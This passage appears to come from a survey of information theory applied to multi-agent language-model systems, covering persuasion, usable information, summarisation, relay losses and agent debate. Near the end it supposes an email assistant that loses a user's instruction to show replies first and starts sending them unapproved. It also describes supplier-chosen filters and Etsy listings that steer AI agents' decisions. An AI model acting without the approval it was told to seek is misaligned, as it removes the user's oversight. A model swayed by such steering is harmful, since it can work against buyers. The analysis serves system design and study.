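With a private code, asking first gave better answers than sending rows at once, even though it delivered fewer tokens on average (28 versus 61). A fixed rule chose the rows in the one-shot version. When the larger Qwen model chose them instead, it sent about five rows although seven would fit, and only 69 answers were right.

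Asking first lost its advantage when software packed the manual into a compact code, because all 64 entries then fitted within the limit. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still received the whole manual every time but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When Chu and Shen raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and left the prompts unchanged, it answered all 25 correctly. The message had contained the missing answers, but the model needed more computation to extract them. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers within the original reasoning limit, though it used about eight times as much computation across all its model calls as the compact message did.

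The ask-first approach helps only if the agent actually asks. Gemma-4-E4B, a model from a different family, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 right, compared with 37 when the fixed rule sent rows immediately. It answered correctly whenever both the code and the right row arrived. Qwen3.5-9B also sometimes sent an empty message, and its reader rarely expressed doubt when this happened. In 17 of the 18 errors that followed, the reader assigned a probability of 0 or 1.

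These tasks make the causes of failure easy to see, but they leave out much of what makes communication hard. Software copied the chosen facts word for word, so no sender could distort them as a prose summary might. The agents knew the rules that had generated each case, and the fixed rule was written with knowledge of which details were irrelevant. The largest manuals came in only 25 versions, so the effect of extra reasoning rests on three answers. The loss from probability reports follows from the arithmetic, so it would affect any model given the same connector task. It is still unknown how often agents omit or misread facts in ordinary work. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test of group decisions in which teams with scattered evidence scored 30.1% and a single agent with all the evidence scored 80.7%, but these scores alone don't separate the three kinds of failure.

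### A filter with its own purpose

None of the filters so far was designed to favour particular decisions by the receiver. But a company might buy its summariser from a supplier that profits from certain decisions. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much someone can gain by choosing the filter when the receiver is perfectly rational and knows exactly how the filter works.

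"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get the same report. Given that report, the judge considers guilt 50% likely, so she convicts all 60, although she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

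This investigation passes 0.28 bits of information about guilt, but only the prosecutor benefits. The judge is right about 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, or 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

The judge's beliefs still obey a constraint. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages to the 30% she began with. For any receiver that knows the filter and updates correctly,

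Σ p(m) p(y|m) = p(y).

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so for any set of beliefs with the right average, some filter produces it. A sender therefore cannot make such a receiver more convinced of guilt on average, but can choose a filter that puts the receiver's belief just above the point where its action changes.

This is harder when errors do more harm. If the judge needed to be 10/11 sure, like the assistant that could escalate an invoice, no investigation could get more than 33% of defendants convicted. The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior. If the judge thought only 29% of defendants were guilty, the same report would leave her less than 50% sure and she would acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior and has to look for an investigation that still works if the prior is unfavourable.

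A receiver that doesn't know the filter isn't protected by the constraint. If the judge wrongly believes that the investigation is perfect, a report of "guilty" makes her certain when she should be 50% sure, and her average belief in guilt rises to 60%. The prosecutor could even report "guilty" every time, and she would convict everyone, whereas a judge who knew of this policy would ignore the reports and acquit.

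Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose and that the prosecutor cannot hide or alter the result. In the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), they suggest that this can happen if the receiver watches the test directly or if an institution forces the sender to report every test and its outcome. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when such an institution is unreliable, using the example of a central bank whose reports influence a firm's investment. A weaker bank is less persuasive because the firm no longer fully trusts its messages.

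The planner in the email assistant is in a similar position if a supplier changes the reader model without notice. Engineers could compare the planner's average belief that a meeting has to move with how often meetings do move. In the judge's case, an average belief in guilt of 60% against a true rate of 30% would show the problem. But an investigation that reported "guilty" for a random 30% of defendants would pass this check while providing no information about any of them, so someone also has to compare individual reports with the facts.

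## Why can a processed message be more useful than the original?

Chu and Shen's larger Qwen model needed extra computation to extract every answer from a compact manual, a difficulty that mutual information does not reflect. *Usable information* accounts for such difficulties, and a filter can increase usable information as well as reduce it.

### Measuring what a receiver can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a *predictive family*, V, the set of forecasting rules open to the receiver. Each rule f turns a message, or no message (written ∅), into probabilities for the possible values of Y. The family might contain all linear formulas, or every function that a certain neural network can compute. It must also allow the receiver to ignore the message. If a rule in the family can give a certain forecast, the family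 must also contain a rule that gives that forecast after every message and after none. Otherwise, getting a message could leave the receiver with fewer options and make its forecasts worse.

The *V-entropy* of Y is the lowest average log-loss that any rule in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|M) = min E[−log₂ f[M](Y)],

with the minimum over the rules f in V. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for a receiver with no message. Usable information, or *V-information*, is the improvement that the message makes possible:

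I_V(M→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|M).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed bell-shaped spread of errors, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

The earlier example of two connectors shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose a single message now contains both the type ordered and the type delivered, and so carries the full bit about whether they match. The receiver is a simple program that gives each field a weight and adds the weights to get the log-odds of a match. No choice of weights does better than a constant forecast of 50%, so the usable information is zero. If a filter compares the two fields and sends "same" or "different", the same program can use the full bit.

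Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with encryption. Imagine that the colleague's email about Tuesday's meeting arrives encrypted with RSA, a scheme in which a public key locks messages and a private key unlocks them. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computing power could work out the private key, so the encrypted and the plain email carry the same mutual information about whether the meeting has to move. A language model without the private key gets almost nothing from the encrypted version. With t for decryption and V for a class of language-processing functions,

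I_V(t(M)→Y) > I_V(M→Y) ≈ 0.

Decryption increases the usable information without changing the mutual information. The private key adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the public key already determines it.

Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. A fast program can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The product therefore provides very little usable information about the primes, even though the primes provide a great deal about the product.

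### Why Shannon's theorem still stands

Xu and colleagues describe the gain from decryption as a violation of the data processing inequality. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say it violates nothing, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. This disagreement is about words, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which decryption does not increase. The corresponding statement about V-information is false, as the connector example proves.

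The difference lies in what the receiver can do for itself. Shannon's inequality covers a receiver that can carry out any processing step on its own, so it never needs another component to do it. A limited receiver may be unable to carry out t. If its family does contain every rule of the form "apply t, then forecast", the inequality holds for V-information too:

I_V(t(M)→Y) ≤ I_V(M→Y).

The simple program breaks this condition because it cannot compare two fields, and the language model breaks it because it cannot decrypt.

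A receiver's usable information also never exceeds the mutual information, as long as the receiver can at least forecast the base rates. A filter can therefore raise a weak receiver's usable information toward the 0.72 bits in the original emails, but not above that.

V-information is often easier to measure than mutual information. Engineers can train one model to predict Y from the message and another to predict it without the message, then compare their log-loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks as the number of examples grows, if the family is not too flexible. The estimate can still be too low if training misses the best rule in the family.

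Zhang and colleagues used this method to test how much information remains after filtering. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the language model T5, the full pairs contained 0.969 bits of usable information about the relation. Zhang and colleagues then masked every word that the two sentences didn't share, which should be the words that matter most for identifying the relation. After masking, 0.289 bits remained, about 30% of the original amount.

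### Randomness and structure for a limited observer

V-information limits the rules a receiver may use but not the work of finding them. A family of all fast programs would include one with the private key written into it, and V-information would count that program even though nobody could find it in a reasonable time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise this objection to the cost of finding a rule, and propose measures that also charge for the length of the predicting program. For data X and a limit T on running time, they choose the program P that minimises

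|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is its length in bits. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random to the observer. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity*, the part that the observer can learn as structure. When Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities with neural networks, the limit on computation covers training as well as prediction.

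A pseudorandom generator shows how a fixed procedure can raise time-bounded entropy. It stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. The string's Shannon entropy is still k, because the k bits determine all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n for an efficient observer, while its epiplexity stays close to constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which is standard in cryptography but unproven.

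Other procedures produce structure. Finzi and colleagues took three rules for updating a row of 64 black or white cells, all about equally short to write down. They ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict the output of one rule and made no progress on another. On the third, they kept improving as computation increased, which is a sign of high epiplexity.

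The order of a message's contents can affect what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that put either the moves or the final position first. Predicting the position from the moves is straightforward, but a model given the position first has to infer how the game reached it. The position-first order led to higher prediction loss and also higher epiplexity, a measure of the structure a model learns from data. After further training, the models that had learned from this order did about as well on chess puzzles as the others and were better at judging which side was ahead. A receiver in training may therefore gain more from a version of the data that is harder to predict. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the learned structure suits a particular task, so it cannot replace a test on that task.

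### When a summary beats the document

Language models can also do better with a processed text than with the original. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of models in which a small *compressor* summarizes a long document and a *predictor*, usually larger, answers a question from the summary. In most tests, the compressor also saw the question and was told to keep whatever was needed to answer it, but not to answer it.

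He and colleagues used five datasets:

| Dataset | Documents | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Invented records of 20 patients | Correct answers |
| FinanceBench | Company filings | Correct answers |
| QASPER | Scientific papers | Correct answers |
| WildChat | Past chats, grouped into invented users | Perplexity |
| FineWeb | Web pages | Perplexity |

GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers were correct. *Perplexity* here measures how poorly another model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts the target answer after reading the summary, so lower is better.

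On the LongHealth benchmark, GPT-4o scored 4 percentage points higher with summaries from the best compressor models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the full documents. The summaries may have helped by removing distractions or by doing part of the reasoning in advance, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Summaries did not help everywhere. On FinanceBench, compressors of this size recovered 97% of the accuracy that GPT-4o achieved with the original text.

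Enlarging the compressor improved accuracy much more than enlarging the predictor, at least over the ranges that He and colleagues compared. On LongHealth, accuracy rose by 60% when a Qwen-2.5 compressor grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the predictor grew from 70 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose by only 12% on LongHealth and 1% on FinanceBench. The larger Qwen compressor also wrote summaries 4.6 times as concise, so it needed only 1.3% more computation per summary. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it starts with a weak compressor and an already capable predictor. Accuracy also improved when the predictor grew from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion, and levelled off after that.

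He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three types:

| Error in the summary | Share | Example from a patient's record |
|---|---:|---|
| Wrong answer | 36.3% | Gives 1995 for a heart diagnosis made by 1989 |
| No answer | 33.3% | Describes a hospital stay in 2020 when the question is about 1995 |
| Missing details | 30.4% | Reports "multiple metastases" without naming most of the organs |

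Nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions. He, Narayan and colleagues point out in *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* that no predictor, however large, can recover what the compressor never provided. Side information is unlikely to fill the gaps when the patient is invented. The wrong answers are a different problem, because a predictor that trusts a false date may end up worse informed than one with no summary.

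### What the information estimate measures

He and colleagues also wanted a way to judge a summary without running the predictor. They estimated the mutual information between document and summary by taking N documents, generating M summaries of each, and calculating

Î = (1/NM) Σ [log p(z_ij|x_i) − log((1/N) Σ p(z_ij|x_l))].

Here z_ij is the j-th summary of document x_i. The outer sum runs over all the summaries and the inner sum over all N documents. Each term compares the summary's probability given its own document with its average probability given each document in the sample. When the compressor received a question, all the probabilities also depend on that question.

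The estimate can never exceed log N, where N is the number of documents. The inner average includes the summary's own document, so it is at least p(z_ij|x_i)/N, and each term is at most log N. With 20 documents, as on LongHealth, FinanceBench and QASPER, the ceiling is 4.3 bits. A summary approaches this ceiling when it is far more probable given its own document than given any of the other 19. An otherwise useless summary that mentioned only a patient's date of birth could come close. Once summaries reach the ceiling, the estimate cannot show whether one is better than another. The largest Qwen and Gemma compressors reached it on LongHealth, and models with only about 3 billion parameters reached it on FinanceBench.

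Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly calculated probabilities with a second model of 7 to 8 billion parameters from another family. Changing this second model raised or lowered the estimates but didn't change their trend with compressor size.

On FineWeb questions whose answers appear in the text, summaries from Llama compressors with higher estimated mutual information led to lower perplexity. The correlation was −0.84, so a straight line accounts for 71% of the variation. The estimate could help engineers shortlist similar compressors for similar work. But larger compressors tend to keep more information and also to write better summaries in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that keeping more information would improve the answers. The result covers one family of compressors on one dataset, and the estimate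 measures information about the whole document, most of which may be irrelevant to the question. A stronger test would hold the compressor fixed and change only how much its summaries retain. He et al. asked compressors for three, six or nine sentences, but neither accuracy nor the estimate changed much, so the test couldn't show whether retaining more information improves answers.

The last experiment used a simplified Deep Research system, in which a predictor splits a research task into eight web searches, compressors summarise the results, and the predictor writes a report. On 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, GPT-4o with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen compressor scored 2.3% higher than GPT-4o with the uncompressed search results, at 28.1% of the cost. A 3-billion-parameter compressor reached 99% of the uncompressed score at 26% of the cost. These figures exclude the cost of running the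 compressors, which He and colleagues assume could run on a user's own device. The score covers comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, so a report could score well even if some facts had changed between the search results and the report.

These results come mostly from models that do not reason at length before answering, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer predictor that handles long documents better might benefit less from a summary, or perform worse with one.

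### The same table in two formats

A filter can affect performance without dropping any facts. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) introduces RePairTQA, a benchmark that pairs each question with two versions of the same table. One version has ordinary columns. In the other, a program has turned some columns into sentences and merged them into a single text column. For example, a supplier's number and account balance become part of a description of the supplier.

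Zhang and colleagues tested seven systems on about 1,600 questions. Some systems have a language model read the table, some have it write a query in the database language SQL, and others combine both methods. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with a human on 96 of 100 sampled cases.

| System | Method | Correct with columns | Correct with sentences |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Reads table | 45.4% | 41.9% |
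| Gemini-2.5-flash | Reads table | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reads table | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| LLM-NL2SQL | Writes query | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| XiYan | Writes query | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| H-STAR | Combines both | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| Weaver | Combines both | 62.2% | 57.7% |

XiYan scored highest of the systems when the data was in columns and lowest when it was in sentences. A query for the ten suppliers with the highest balances needs a column of balances to sort, and when the balances are written in sentences, the query fails or returns the wrong rows. GPT-4o lost only 3.4 points when it read the tables directly, but XiYan, which used GPT-4o to write its queries, lost 45.5. Both systems used the same language model, so the receiver whose limits matter here is the whole system, including the database program.

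Since the sentences contain the same values as the columns, either version could in principle be converted into the other. The two would then be equal under both mutual information and Blackwell's order. The benchmark depends on a faithful conversion, so Zhang and colleagues corrected the sentence templates that GPT-4o had drafted. On simple lookups, Weaver sometimes did better with the sentences than with the columns, perhaps because the sentences resemble the text on which language models train.

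In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail Even When Each Component Works Correctly?*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani extend the lesson to agents that exchange tool outputs and other structured data. They tested questions about tables, not whole teams of agents, but a component that writes database queries would face the same difficulty if it received prose from another component.

### When the receiver changes

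A text can also become more informative for one receiver while staying equally informative for another. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured this in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had GPT-5-mini decide which listings to select, then trained versions of a Llama model to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. After the release of ChatGPT, the text of new listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human readers found little or no change in how much usable information the text gave people.

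The listings may have changed because sellers deliberately wrote for AI agents, copied successful competitors or altered their style for other reasons. The extra bits are also about what an agent will decide, not whether the product is good. A seller who benefits from the decision is in a similar position to the prosecutor in "Bayesian Persuasion". A listing that makes an agent's choice more predictable does not necessarily make that choice better for the buyer.

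A filter's effect therefore has to be stated for a particular receiver, and receivers change. If a new model can use every forecasting rule the old one could, plus others, its best achievable loss on the same message will be the same or lower. Giving the old model more computation can also lower this loss.

A better planner may be able to use a clumsy summary, but a better model may also infer the colleague's operation from a summary meant to withhold it. If a small model fails to infer the operation in a test, that doesn't show that other models would fail. Similarly, a filter that hides a fact from every linear predictor may still reveal it to a nonlinear one. If the company keeps its old summaries, a stronger model can read them years later with more side information.

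## How much do language models lose when they relay messages?

The data processing inequality limits what a relay can deliver, but it doesn't predict how far below that limit a real relay will fall. In experiments, the loss ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than half of the correct answers. The loss seems to depend heavily on whether the later models can still read the original question.

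### A relay that hides the question

The largest losses come from Ao and colleagues. They took 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini answer them either alone or as a chain of agents:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Two agents | 41.2% |
| Three agents | 43.5% |
| Five agents | 22.5% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The reasoning model o4-mini also fell, from 89.9% alone to 37.0% in a chain of three.

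Each later agent in these chains saw only the previous agent's message. The first agent read the question and its options, and was told to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, without answering it. In the three-agent chain, the second agent reasoned through the choices using only that analysis, and the third picked a letter based on the second agent's text. The first agent wasn't told to copy out the options, and if it left out their letters, a later agent could work out the right answer and still not know which letter to pick.

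The instructions for the first message may therefore explain much of the 47-point drop. The theorem that such a team cannot beat an ideal decision-maker doesn't predict a drop that large, and a first agent that forwarded the question word for word would probably have avoided most of it. The scores also combine failures to include facts in a message with failures to use them correctly, which Chu and Shen separated in their simpler tasks.

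In another version, the agents relayed their probabilities for options A to D instead of prose. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain got 75.2% right with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. Prose did much better on these 50 questions than on the full 200, so the 75.2% isn't comparable with the 43.5% in the table. Ao and colleagues credit the structured format. But the first agent in the probability chain had to estimate the answer, while the first agent in the prose chain was told not to give it. A fairer comparison would let the prose agent state its answer too.

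Ao and colleagues also tested whether accuracy fell more when beliefs were more distorted, as their stage-by-stage account of log-loss would suggest. For each question, they compared the probabilities that GPT-4.1-mini gave the four answer letters when working alone with those it gave at the end of a chain. Questions with a larger shift also had a larger drop in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72 for chains of three agents and 0.44 for chains of five. This only weakly supports the theory, because the single agent was right nine times in ten, so almost anything that moved the final probabilities away from its own would have lowered accuracy.

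### One agent with the full context

Most teams of agents don't hide the question from their members. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ask whether a team still loses something when everyone can read it. Their argument applies the easy half of Blackwell's theorem to a team. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, including its own earlier reasoning, and let M be the messages that a team would write from C. The single agent could write M for itself, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's:

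P(error | C) ≤ P(error | M).

The argument assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly. It also ignores computation, although a real agent would have to use tokens to imitate a whole team. The inequality therefore cannot show which arrangement performs better with the same amount of reasoning.

To settle it by experiment, Tran and Kiela set equal limits on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose answers depend on several linked facts, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the *sequential* team, a planner divides the question into steps, one agent carries out each step after reading the earlier results, and an aggregator gives the answer. In the *debate* team, two agents answer and criticise each other before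 a judge chooses. The table shows average accuracy over all four models and both sets of questions:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Every agent in the sequential team saw the original question, so the messages filtered only the other agents' reasoning. With a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens or more, the team scored 3 to 4 points below the single agent, a small loss compared with the 47 points lost in the relay that hid the question. The difference nearly vanished when thinking was unlimited. Tran and Kiela tested five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue without a limit, and the single agent led by 0.3 points or less in four of them.

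The exception at 100 tokens comes mostly from unequal computation. Tran and Kiela attribute it to the lack of useful reasoning at such a small budget, but the limit is only a guide for Gemini, so its teams could exceed it. On FRAMES, the sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents used 281 thinking tokens by the service's own count and scored 65.4%, while the single agent used 84 and scored 36.8%. Qwen and DeepSeek stayed within the limit, and their sequential teams led the single agents by only 2 points on average.

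Higher limits favoured the teams in a different way, because a single agent often stopped early. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, a lone Qwen model used about 1,300 and got 26.3% right, while the debate team used about 4,100 and got 24.0%. Debate consistently beat the ordinary single agent only on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it led at every limit, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A single agent prompted to weigh several interpretations before answering scored 45.5%, so most of that lead may have come from getting Gemini to think for longer.

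Tran and Kiela also examined the reasoning behind individual mistakes. On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the rest it never appeared, and Tran and Kiela describe teams that explored too many names and drifted from the question. Dropping an answer that had already appeared therefore explains fewer than a fifth of these failures, though some of the drift may have begun when a smaller fact was lost between agents.

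### When an agent's own notes are damaged

If a single agent uses its context badly, Tran and Kiela's argument no longer guarantees that it will match a team. They tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue. According to their description, the model first wrote out its reasoning, a program corrupted that text but left the question intact, and the model then answered from the corrupted version.

| Damage to the reasoning | One agent | Sequential team |
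|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team overtook the single agent only under heavy replacement or masking, because the single agent's performance fell while the team's stayed about the same. The team may have been steadier because each agent wrote a new message after its own notes were damaged, so the next agent started from clean text.

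These results have little bearing on whether, in practice, to divide up a context that is too large for one model. Replacing a model's notes with random words doesn't resemble the effect of a long document, and the single agent was still ahead in the most realistic test, which added irrelevant sentences. He and colleagues found better evidence for dividing a long context in their work with patient records, where GPT-4o answered more accurately from another model's summaries than from the full text.

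### What extra agents would have to add

*PACE* names three conditions under which communication could raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, they have access to an outside check, or they are different models that tend to make different mistakes. It calls these conditions candidates because the studies it reviewed don't establish that any of them has this effect.

New evidence can help. Ao and colleagues invented 200 entities that no model could have learned about in training and asked GPT-4.1-mini questions about them. It got 24.3% right alone and 82.7% with a tool for looking them up. On ordinary MMLU questions, where the model already knew most of the answers, access to Wikipedia didn't help. The model scored 87.2% with it and 90.7% without it. But these tests gave the tool to a single agent, so they measure the value of the evidence, not of a second agent. A system with two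 specialists and an aggregator scored 89.8% whether the specialists searched different sources or both searched Wikipedia.

Agents that hold different evidence also have to tell one another about it. *PACE* tests this with a *hidden profile*, a type of task that psychologists devised to study group decisions. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of another six criteria, which favoured the right one. The results were:

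| Arrangement | Correct choices |
|---|---:|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate between agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| The same debate with messages from unrelated cases | 24.8% |
| A vote over 30 separate answers from partial evidence | 1.0% |

The debate was more accurate than the vote with almost the same number of tokens, but less accurate than a random choice, which would be right 25% of the time. All the agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. Most agents began by choosing the wrong candidate, then kept that choice because their peers agreed with it. An agent whose four peers had made the same wrong choice abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time when it read messages from unrelated cases. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters did even worse. It was right in all 50 cases with the full evidence and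 in none with the evidence split up, and 94% of the text it wrote was private reasoning.

Both models are small, and a stronger one might share its evidence more fully. Still, the experiment shows that a team can hold all the necessary facts without its agents sharing them. The agents could have sent one another the six short criteria in very few tokens, and a single call that received them reached 92.5% using only 777 tokens.

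Having agents check one another's answers didn't help much either when they all had the same evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five copies of Llama debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, while a vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% with fewer tokens. That difference is within the margin of error, but all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. Anyone who sees only the final answers therefore has reason to be careful about treating agreement after a debate as confirmation.

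The evidence for the other two conditions is thin. Combining Llama with a model from another family made their mistakes less alike but improved the vote by only 0.3 points. In 80 programming tasks that gave agents separate parts of the evidence and an outside check on their work, agents scored 8.7 points higher with real messages than with irrelevant ones, with an uncertainty range from 1.3 points worse to 18.8 points better.

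Much of the apparent benefit of teams in published work comes from comparing them with a single model that answers only once. *PACE* collected results from nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the same study also tested a single model that could combine several of its own answers. The team's lead disappeared against that model in 53 of the 123. This proportion can't be generalized to all team results, because the nine studies aren't a random sample and six of them were designed as sceptical audits. *PACE* also qualifies Tran and Kiela's result. In its sample from their study, teams trailed the single agent by an average of 0.7 points across all budgets. Excluding the sequential team changed the average to a 0.2-point lead, which was due to the 100-token tests.

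### Keeping the answer and losing the evidence

Accuracy alone can hide a loss, because a model may remember the right answer from training while its explanation drifts away from the evidence in front of it. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argues that debate between copies of one model tends to have this effect. Let E be the evidence and Oₜ everything the agents write in round t. If the agents see E only at the start, and in each later round see only what they wrote in the round before, then

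E → O₀ → O₁ → O₂ → …

is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives I(E;Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E;Oₜ).

This much is correct. A step that can turn different inputs into the same output, as a summary or a vote does, can still preserve all the input's information about E, for example when it only deletes accidental repetitions. Shin's further claim that such a step must lose information is therefore too strong.

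The bound also requires that later agents get the evidence only through earlier agents' messages. Shin accepts that this excludes debates that show the evidence again in each round, but suggests that the bound may cover a single model's long chain of reasoning. However, a model usually still has the evidence in its context while it reasons, and can consult it at every step. Longer reasoning may still go wrong, but the bound gives no reason to expect it.

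Shin used GPT-4o to judge 300 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, which supplies evidence for each claim. A program gave each explanation a support score by splitting it into statements and giving credit for each one that a passage of evidence supported. GPT-4o scored 0.349 without debate. One form of debate kept 88% of the original accuracy, but the support score fell to about 0.20. With majority voting, the support score fell to 0.006, or 1.7% of the original.

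That last figure mostly reflects how little text the program had to score. The vote produced only a verdict of about 30 characters, with hardly any explanation, however well the agents had reasoned beforehand. It is more useful to compare two methods that kept their explanations. GPT-4o scored 0.308 when it questioned its own reasoning without going back to the evidence, while a method that checked each doubtful statement against the evidence scored 0.343. Checking the evidence helped, but the method that didn't do so still kept 88% of the original score.

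The ranking depends heavily on the measure. FActScore, an established test of whether the individual statements in a text are true, gave one of the debate methods 0.59 and GPT-4o without debate 0.32, the opposite of Shin's ranking. Shin attributes this to debate producing true statements that have little to do with the evidence supplied. Human readers could in principle check this, but those Shin recruited agreed with one another hardly more often than chance. Shin also says that the support score doesn't estimate mutual information, so a fall in the score doesn't test the theorem directly.

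### Rewriting and shortening

Each step in a relay may also introduce new mistakes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate text repeatedly and found that distortion built up along the chain. The amount depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting reduced it. They call some degradation inevitable, but this finding comes from translation experiments, where every step has to rewrite every sentence. A chain can even correct earlier mistakes if each model receives the original text along with the latest version.

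An agent working on a long task can relay messages to itself. Suppose the user of the email assistant first asks the planner to show her every reply before sending it. When the conversation no longer fits in the planner's context, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary lists the meetings that have moved and the people still waiting for an answer but omits her request, the planner may start sending replies without showing them to her.

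The risk of losing the request grows each time the harness shortens the conversation, because once a summary omits the request, later summaries can't restore it. If each new summary has a 95% chance of keeping the request, independently of the others, the chance that it survives ten summaries is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 95% is illustrative, and real summaries might do better or worse.

Engineers can avoid this by storing standing instructions separately and adding them word for word to the context after every summary. They could also save the full conversation and let the planner search it. Search works well when the task clearly requires a specific detail, such as the date of a meeting, but a planner that has lost an instruction may have no reason to look for it.

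## Can a filter remove one fact and keep the rest?

Removing one chosen fact while keeping everything else is often hard and sometimes impossible. In the email assistant example, people who move meetings may be more likely than others to be having medical treatment. If so, whether a meeting has to move (Y) is a clue to the private fact (S), and a filter that passes on Y also passes on the clue.

### The bottleneck and the funnel

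Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced one way to design such a filter in *The information bottleneck method*. The *information bottleneck* keeps what predicts Y and drops as much of the rest as possible. It chooses the probabilities p(m|x) that

minimise I(X;M) subject to I(Y;M) ≥ R,

where R is the amount of information about Y that the receiver needs. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes this as a balance between the relevance of a message and its complexity.

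The *privacy funnel* instead tries to hide a particular fact. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, defined it as the filter that will

minimise I(S;M) subject to I(X;M) ≥ R.

This version keeps information about X in general. For a planner that needs only one fact, the condition becomes I(Y;M) ≥ R.

The two designs can treat the same sentence differently. Suppose an email says that Tuesday's meeting may have to move and also mentions an operation. The bottleneck's objective favors keeping the mention of the operation, because it makes a move more likely. The funnel's objective favors deleting it, but gives no reason to delete a long passage about the office party.

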